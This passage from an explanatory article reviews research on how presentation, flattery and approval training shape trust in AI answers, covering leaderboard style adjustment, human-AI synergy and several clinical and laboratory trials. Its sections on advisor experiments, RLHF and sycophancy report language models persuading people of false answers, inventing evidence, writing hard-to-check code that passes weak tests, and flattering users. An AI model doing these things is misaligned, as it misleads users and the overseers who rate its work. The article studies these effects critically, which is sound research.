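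Three differences between the experiments may explain why wording strongly affected people's confidence in the first set but not their trust in this one. Most people have their own opinion on whether a behaviour is acceptable, whereas the participants who judged hard exam questions had little to go on except the model's explanation. "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" is also a much plainer warning than a few words like "perhaps". Finally, participants in the earlier experiments could compare 40 answers in different tones, while these participants read only one.

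### An advisor that is always wrong

People who use a model repeatedly might learn to ignore its manner and judge it by its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and averaged about 49 percent correct. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

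The advisor was usually a language model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched answers.

In the first experiment, 123 people learned the correct answer after each conversation. Advisors with worse records persuaded fewer people, but still a majority. On the last question, the advisor persuaded 95 percent of participants when it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 percent when it had been right on half of them, and 61 percent when it had been wrong on all four. People had very little confidence in their first answers to these questions, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would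 have switched by chance.

The second experiment, with 128 people, was the same except that participants never learned the correct answers. The advisor's record now made no detectable difference, with success rates of 90, 88 and 89 percent.

The third experiment, with 420 people, assigned feedback at random and used a stricter test. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always tried to talk them out of a right answer. Half of the participants had no conversation and received only a hint stating which answer was correct.

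| Form of advice in the third experiment | Told the correct answers? | Persuaded by an advisor with a perfect record | Persuaded by an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Again, the advisor's record mattered only when people learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, the always-wrong advisor persuaded slightly more people in conversation than the always-right one, but chance could easily explain the difference.

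Overall, 42 percent of people switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a hint that recommended the same answer. The difference reflects the arguments a conversation adds as well as its style, so it isn't a pure test of polish. The extra persuasion left people worse off because the answer was wrong.

Participants noticed the errors to some extent. In the second experiment, those with the always-wrong advisor rated its errors as more frequent than those with the always-right advisor did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were persuaded just as often. Reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes.

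In the fourth experiment, some participants acted as advisors. Counting all five conversations, language models persuaded people 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent. The models' messages were about four times as long, but nobody varied their length, so we can't say how much length contributed to the difference. In the conversations with models across all four experiments, flattery was associated with more success (odds 1.55 times as high), while the number of messages had little or no relation to success. The flattery may have helped persuade people, or the models may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

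On the final questions of the first two experiments, where people had little confidence, Jones and colleagues found no persuasive advantage for true claims over false ones, contrary to what they had expected. In pooled conversations from all four experiments, models persuaded people 81 percent of the time with true claims and 71 percent with false ones. The gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident in their first answer, and about 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. Being right therefore seems to help a model least on topics people don't know about, which are the ones they most often ask about.

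An ordinary assistant has no instructions to argue for a false answer, so these success rates are more like an upper limit than a forecast. A five-question record is also very short. The result about feedback is more likely to apply to ordinary use, because users often don't find out whether an answer was right.

### Adjusting ratings for style

If presentation affects which answers people believe, it probably affects which ones they prefer. This matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. To turn these votes into ratings, leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ. The difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. Analysts can add a term for style:

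logit P(A beats B) = θA − θB + β × (style of A − style of B)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The style difference might be the number of extra words in A's answer, and β measures how much that difference sways the vote. A computer estimates the strengths and β together from all the votes.

Suppose that A and B are equally good, so θA − θB is zero, but A's answers are more polished and the style term is 0.5. The odds that A wins are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62 percent. Without a style term, A's extra wins would count as strength, and the leaderboard would rate A about 87 points higher, on the usual scale where 400 points means odds of ten to one. With the style term, the two models get the same rating. An analyst can estimate how often A would win if the answers had the same style by setting the style difference to zero,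 which gives 50 percent. A length-controlled win rate uses this idea, with length as the style feature.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment on Chatbot Arena, partly to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. Controlling for length and for formatting such as headings and bold text changed the ranking. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranked models that can read images, attributes the position of its best open model, InternVL2, largely to style.

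Estimates of the length coefficient, β, differ. *RSI Arena* found a value of 0.169 in one stage of its voting (95 percent interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in another (0.242 to 0.559). The leaderboard's own 2024 estimate was 0.249. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that length mattered more than any kind of formatting, but a recent French analysis found that bold text mattered more than length. A correction estimated from one group of voters may therefore be the wrong size for another.

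*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed analysis, covers about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When bold text was considered alone, one standard deviation more of it (roughly the size of a typical difference between answers) went with 27 percent higher odds of winning. This fell to 19 percent when the analysis also included other formatting, and to 11 percent when it included length and language as well. Polished answers tend to have all of these features, so the estimate for each one depends on which others the analysis includes.

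In the full analysis, length raised the odds of winning by 8 percent and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 17 percent. These effects are small for any single vote. Between two equally strong models, an 11 percent increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The style terms also hardly improved the prediction of individual votes. The equation predicted 63.5 percent of them correctly with formatting alone and 64.2 percent with all the features.

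Even so, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, fell by 48. Many models have similar ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past dozens of others.

### When length is substance

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is thorough, and β includes both effects.

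Suppose that A beats B in 60 percent of votes, that A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and that β for length is 0.25. A win rate of 60 percent has a logit of 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.16, so the adjusted win rate is 54 percent. Whether that is the right figure depends on why voters preferred longer answers, and the votes could be the same whatever the reason. If voters simply like the look of long answers, 54 percent is right. If longer answers won only because they dealt with more of the question, the adjustment removes a real advantage, and the right figure is 60 percent. If the two reasons matter equally, it is 57 percent.

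Giving each model a separate strength in the equation doesn't isolate the effect of length. β then depends largely on comparisons within a model, such as whether its longer answers win more often than its shorter ones, and the longer answers may also be more complete.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked their adjusted rankings against external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made them better measures of capability. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The difference between them shows how much a model's position depends on assumptions about style.

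The adjustment also misses any feature that nobody measured, so adjusting for length and formatting doesn't account for a confident tone or flattery. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the leaderboard's method to emoji and emotional tone. Adjusting for tone raises the same difficulty as adjusting for length, because a positive tone may go along with better answers, as Arena acknowledges.

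Experiments can help because they vary length on purpose. In the work by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors, which suggests that some of the preference for length is unjustified. But most participants were not experts, and they saw only one answer to each question. In the bus report, the note that last year's total covered only eleven months was one comment in a long reply. A shorter reply might have left it out, which would have made the report worse.

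### Do LLM judges have the same biases?

An LLM judge is a language model used to grade, label or estimate something in place of a human rater. Developers often use LLM judges to compare models because they are much cheaper than people, but the evidence suggests that polish can sway them. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, and found that the ratings did not penalize factual errors enough. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as people intend.

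Judges do better when their task is precise. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4o to check short trivia answers against a list of correct ones, and it agreed with human scorers 97 percent of the time. Answers this short leave little room for style, and GPT-4o had the correct answers to compare them with.

Park and colleagues gave six models the same flawed arguments as their human participants. Like the people, the models had most trouble with missing steps, finding 30 to 68 percent of them, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. In a further test of different instructions, detection of missing steps rose from 31 percent with a generic request for errors to 79 percent when the request listed the possible types of error, and false alarms did not increase. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90 percent, but it also led to false alarms on half of the sound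 arguments.

These tests varied the type of error and the instructions, so they don't show whether a confident tone also makes a model miss errors. To find out, researchers could give LLM judges the hedged and confident versions of the same argument and compare their verdicts. Until then, high agreement between an LLM judge and human raters is weak evidence that either is right, because both may prefer the more polished answer.

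## Does training on human approval make models more convincing than correct?

Developers use people's ratings to train models as well as to rank them, so raters' tendency to favor confident or polished answers can affect what the next model produces. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model to predict people's ratings. Raters have only a few minutes for each answer, so a language model can get higher ratings by giving better answers or by making errors that are harder to see.

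### Two ways to raise approval

Suppose raters approve 90 percent of a model's correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, because they don't have time to find every error. Their overall approval is

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f is the share of wrong answers that they approve. If half of the answers are correct, approval is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 percent.

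Training could raise approval to 75 percent by making 70 percent of the answers correct. It could also reach 75 percent with no more correct answers than before, by making the wrong ones convincing enough that raters approve 60 percent of them. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so training tends towards whichever is easier to reach. That may well be the correct answer when the model has the information it needs, but when the question is beyond the model, training can raise approval only by making the wrong answer more convincing.

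When raters miss more errors, the reward for being right also shrinks. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval by t − f, which is 50 points at the start of the example and 30 points once raters approve 60 percent of the wrong answers.

In practice, the language model is trained to score well with the reward model, which only imitates the raters. It may produce answers that the reward model scores highly but that any person would reject at a glance. Developers can catch this by reading a few answers. Answers that also fool people would be harder to catch, because they could fool the developers too.

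### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect by comparing small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

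For question answering, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model, which predicted how people would judge such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reasonably approximated their evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

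Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced the work, and both earned more for judging it correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so few people could have read a whole passage in three minutes.

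| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reported increases in wrong answers accepted, 24.1 percent for questions and 18.3 percent for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60 percent more wrong answers than before. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

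Wen and colleagues counted accepted errors only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the increase. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase didn't come from just a few gullible people. The evaluators also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540).

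RLHF also changed the kinds of errors the models made. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and evaluators found its invented evidence more believable. On one programming problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58 percent of the tests, and its clear layout let evaluators see that it missed a condition. The program written after RLHF passed only 33 percent, but its logic was so tangled that evaluators resorted to running tests of their own, and it passed all three that they wrote.

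As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded directly for correct answers. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What the models could not see

The reward may have been much less realistic than it seemed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, found from the code that the reward models had judged answers without the passage. The models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

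The language model had hardly seen the passages either, because the code cut each one off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent did not. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. It had almost no way to raise c in the approval formula, so the main way left to raise approval was to make its errors more convincing.

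They found a milder version of the problem in programming. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged it to write dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the programming model to test this.

They did retrain the question-answering model with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with a drop from about 52 to about 50 percent in the original experiment.

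It is less clear which change made the difference. When the researchers kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full passages account for most of the gain in accuracy, but something else stopped the decline. This fits poorly with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern. They didn't test the new model and instructions separately, and they argue that the original result is fragile whichever one mattered.

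According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the flaws part of the design because people who evaluate answers also have limited information. The team's first author pointed out that human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the full passages. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in deciding what was correct, and that the original paper never mentions the restrictions. A table in that paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text describes the training as standard and doesn't discuss the omission.

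The team's defence works better for the reward model than for the language model. A reward model without access to the passage is an exaggerated version of a hurried rater. But cutting the language model's copy of the passage prevented it from learning to answer correctly, so a developer who wanted a useful model wouldn't do it.

Chandna and colleagues ran no new tests with human evaluators for their critique. A model with 72 percent accuracy still gives 28 wrong answers in every 100, and they didn't measure whether people accept more of those than before. They looked for a reward that rises while accuracy falls, but a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot. Their new run undermines the claim that RLHF doesn't improve correctness, but it doesn't show whether RLHF makes errors more convincing.

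Together, the two investigations suggest that training on human approval can produce persuasive errors when a model can't find the right answer, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the original experiments reveal much about how large the effect is when developers use paid raters.

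### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with what the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. This takes no skill at argument, since the user already accepts the claim. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on ratings makes sycophancy more common. They start from the standard aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards.

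Suppose the analyst wrongly tells a model that a national trend explains the fall in bus passengers. Before training, the model agrees with her in 20 percent of its answers, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. If agreeing answers receive one more point of reward than corrections, and β is 1, the odds become 0.25 × e, or about 0.68, and the model agrees about 40 percent of the time. If corrections receive the extra point instead, agreement falls to about 8 percent. When agreement is rewarded, a model that initially agreed 1 percent of the time would agree just under 3 percent of the time. Training therefore has much less effect on answers that the model already gives consistently.

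The example assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. If rewards vary and a few agreeing answers earn very high ones, strong training can make the model agree more often, even if corrections earn more on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a mistaken user over answers that correct the mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, so correction earned more on most questions.

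They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to on the others. A model trained with RLHF also agreed with mistakes more often overall than its earlier version did. Approval training can thus make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic overall, for example if the original model's answers varied more between agreeing and disagreeing on the questions where the reward favoured agreement.

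In theory, developers could fix this by subtracting the extra reward from agreeing answers. In the example, subtracting one point would return agreement to 20 percent. But developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when users only imply what they believe. A model might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

The bias may depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that it is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up rate answers to their own requests. A paid rater who reads someone else's request may not share that person's mistake.

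In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite a report from the same year in which OpenAI blamed lapses in its models' behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. They consider such reports consistent with their explanation, but note that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the training method.

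### What flattering answers do to people

When a model agrees with people, it can affect what they decide to do as well as how they rate its answer. The news site The Decoder gives an example from research on personal advice. Someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

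In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

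In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute like these and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified or one that treated their actions as unjustified.

| Flattering model compared with critical model | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
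|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (seven-point scale) | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (seven-point scale) | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the flattering model more. They called it objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many of them seem to have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion. In the 2026 *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in total. They find that even one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility.

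The experiment on people's own conflicts had no neutral comparison. The researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the criticism, which could have made people more apologetic and less fond of the model. Measuring the effect of flattery alone would also have required a group that talked to an even-handed model or to nobody.

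It is also hard to say which group judged better. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already judged the writer to be at fault, so greater confidence that they were right moved participants away from that verdict. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have been right to keep their position. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

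Still, people rated answers more highly when the answers left them more convinced they were right, even in disputes where most outsiders thought they were wrong. Training a model on those ratings would reward flattery. The same could happen in shared work if a model praises a weak draft, because the writer may rate the reply highly and leave the draft as it is.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

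*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that RLHF makes language models more persuasive. Experiments can measure how persuasive a model is. But if researchers tell the model which position to defend, as Jones and colleagues did, the results can't show how often it misleads people who only want help.

Wen and colleagues criticised earlier research on deception for deliberately inducing the behaviour it studied, and designed their experiment to avoid this. They did not instruct the model to deceive, but if the critique of their code is right, honest work could do little to increase the model's reward.

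A change in belief is also different from a change in the work, as the bus report example showed. To test whether approval training harms shared work, researchers could give analysts a model from either before or after RLHF, with the same access to sources, and have blinded experts grade the finished reports. If analysts rated the later model higher but produced no better reports with it, the extra approval would reflect only apparent help.

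Gains in persuasiveness can also be useful, though. When Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on correctness alone, it chose the right answer more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure. An analyst who gets a correct answer but doesn't believe it may write the same report she would have written without the model.

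## What happens to the result when the model is removed or replaced?

Researchers can measure how much a model contributed to finished work by removing or replacing it and grading what people then produce. Engineers use the term "ablation" for removing or replacing one part of a system to find out what it was doing. Researchers usually do this by giving different groups different kinds of help.

### Six groups and their differences

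In the running example, analysts average 60 alone, 64 with a search engine and 66 with the model. Suppose researchers add three more groups. In the first, the model writes the report by itself from the same notes and scores 72. In the second, analysts use an older, weaker model and average 65. The third is a sham, like the dummy pill in a drug trial. Researchers tell these analysts that an AI is helping them in the background when there is none, and they average 61.

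| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and working alone | 66 − 60 = 6 | Everything that comes with having the model, including the effect of expecting help |
| Full model and search engine | 66 − 64 = 2 | What the model offers beyond an ordinary tool |
| Sham AI and working alone | 61 − 60 = 1 | The effect of expecting help |
| Full model and sham AI | 66 − 61 = 5 | The effect of the model's answers, if both groups expect the same help |
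| Full model and weaker model | 66 − 65 = 1 | The value of the stronger model's extra ability |
| Full model and model alone | 66 − 72 = −6 | What the analyst adds to the model's own work, or takes away from it |

A difference between groups measures the effect of a single factor only if the groups are alike in everything else. For example, if the analysts with the model could also use the search engine, the 2 points are what the model adds to search. If they couldn't, the 2 points are the effect of replacing search with the model, and analysts with both might have scored higher.

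Synergy is the amount by which person and model together beat the better of the two working alone:

synergy = score together − the higher of (person alone, model alone)

The analyst scores 66 with the model's help, which is 6 points more than she scores alone but 6 points less than the model scores alone (66 − 72 = −6). An employer who cared only about the score would let the model write the report. An employer might still want the analyst if the score leaves out something important, such as having a person who can answer the council's questions.

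Synergy compares the pair's score with the higher of the two scores that the person and the model get alone, so it can't exceed the person's gain over working alone. Estimates of synergy tend to be slightly too low when the person and the model are about equally good, because chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and using the higher score raises the baseline.

METR's trial with 16 programmers compared work with AI only to work without it, so it can't be used to measure synergy. To measure synergy, researchers also need a group in which the model works alone, and most don't include one.

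### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and these provided 370 comparisons. Most of the AI systems were not language models, and about 85 percent of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options.

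The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The analysts' scores typically lie about 15 points from the average, so a 6-point difference gives a g of 0.4.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07). For the analysts, this would mean a gain of nearly 10 points and synergy of about −3 points.

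The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, synergy was positive, at 0.46. When the AI was better, synergy was −0.54, although people gained more over working alone (0.74). One of the experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people alone | Synergy |
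|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They didn't test this, but it fits the numbers. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling the AI, and they must have rejected its correct answers more often than they fixed its wrong ones. Overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, can stop people from beating a stronger AI, but it can't explain why these people did worse than the AI alone. Someone who accepted every answer would have matched the AI's score of 73 percent.

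Synergy was also higher for tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, than for decisions. The average for creation tasks was 0.19, but it came from only 34 comparisons, and the true value could easily be zero (−0.09 to 0.48).

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The gain over people alone was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Synergy was lower than in the 2024 analysis, but the intervals overlap, so this isn't good evidence that it has got worse.

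Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In the other nine-tenths, researchers can tell whether AI helped people but not whether people improved on the AI. The 171 may also be unusual, because researchers can include a model-alone group only when they can hand the whole task to a model, which excludes tasks like writing a report that requires phone calls to the bus company.

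Gains and synergy were both larger when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, too few to reach a conclusion. The new result is more encouraging, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as an idea to test.

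The 2026 figures could be inaccurate for two reasons. First, the pattern of results suggests that small studies reported larger gains, which could make 0.53 too high. Second, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on a different family of models check more, but they acknowledge that both sets of models could make the same mistakes.

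### Physicians with GPT-4

An average over hundreds of experiments can't show why a good model fails to help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides a well-documented example. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their ordinary resources, such as Google or the medical reference service UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had used the model gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

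The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95 percent interval −4 to 8). As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that physicians do equally well with and without the model.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for physicians using it. Going by these medians, synergy was 76 − 92 = −16 points. The physicians could have scored far higher by copying the model's answers, if they had received the same ones.

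The physicians probably didn't receive the same answers from GPT-4 that it gave when tested alone. Goh and colleagues had refined their instructions over several rounds before testing GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote theirs on the spot. Nine of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. The model-alone group therefore had better instructions than the physicians' group, as well as no physician. To separate the two effects, researchers could show physicians the answers GPT-4 gave to the refined instructions, or grade GPT-4's answers to the physicians' instructions.

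Other explanations are that the physicians stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test any of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes.

The name "model alone" is also slightly misleading, because clinicians had selected the relevant facts about each patient and written them up before GPT-4 saw the case. A physician in a clinic has to obtain those facts by questioning and examining the patient. Similarly, if the model scores 72 on the bus report using the analyst's notes, some of that score is due to whoever took the notes.

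A second trial of the same model had a more favourable result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about how to manage a patient's care. All of them had ordinary resources, and half also had GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 may help more with managing care than with diagnosis, but the two trials' intervals overlap widely, so the benefit may be much the same in both and the difference due to chance.

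Both trials used a model from 2023, when few physicians had much practice with language models. The trials are therefore less useful for estimating how much today's models help physicians than for showing that a model's score alone doesn't predict how much it helps.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model can't do laboratory work itself, so a laboratory trial compares people with and without its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The concern was that models might help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, three of which together represented the core steps of producing a virus.

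The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to use the internet without any AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The difference between the groups therefore measures what the models add to ordinary online resources.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, we can learn little from the trial about whether models helped people complete the tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

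Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Tasks reveal little about how much a model helps when almost everyone fails them or almost everyone can do them without help.

The researchers combined results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range, given the statistical model and the data. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a threefold one is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

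The results were clearer when the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of people succeeded with models than without. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

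Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Outside experts and people with strong forecasting records had also been optimistic about the models' help, predicting that 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of those without would complete the core tasks.

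### Help that isn't there

Everyone in the laboratory trial knew whether they had a model, so part of any difference could come from their expectations. Sham experiments measure the effect of expectations directly. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two such experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Participants were told that an AI was adapting word puzzles to suit them, but the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. Those who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and they kept this belief after finishing.

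Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether believing that an AI is helping affects performance. Each of 64 people saw a letter flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it was. No AI was involved at any point, but for half of the trials they believed that one was adjusting the pace to their stress level, supposedly measured through electrodes on their fingers.

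With the sham AI, people responded in an average of 604 milliseconds and were right 90.07 percent of the time, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35 percent without it. The improvement was very small but too consistent to attribute to chance. By comparison, practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

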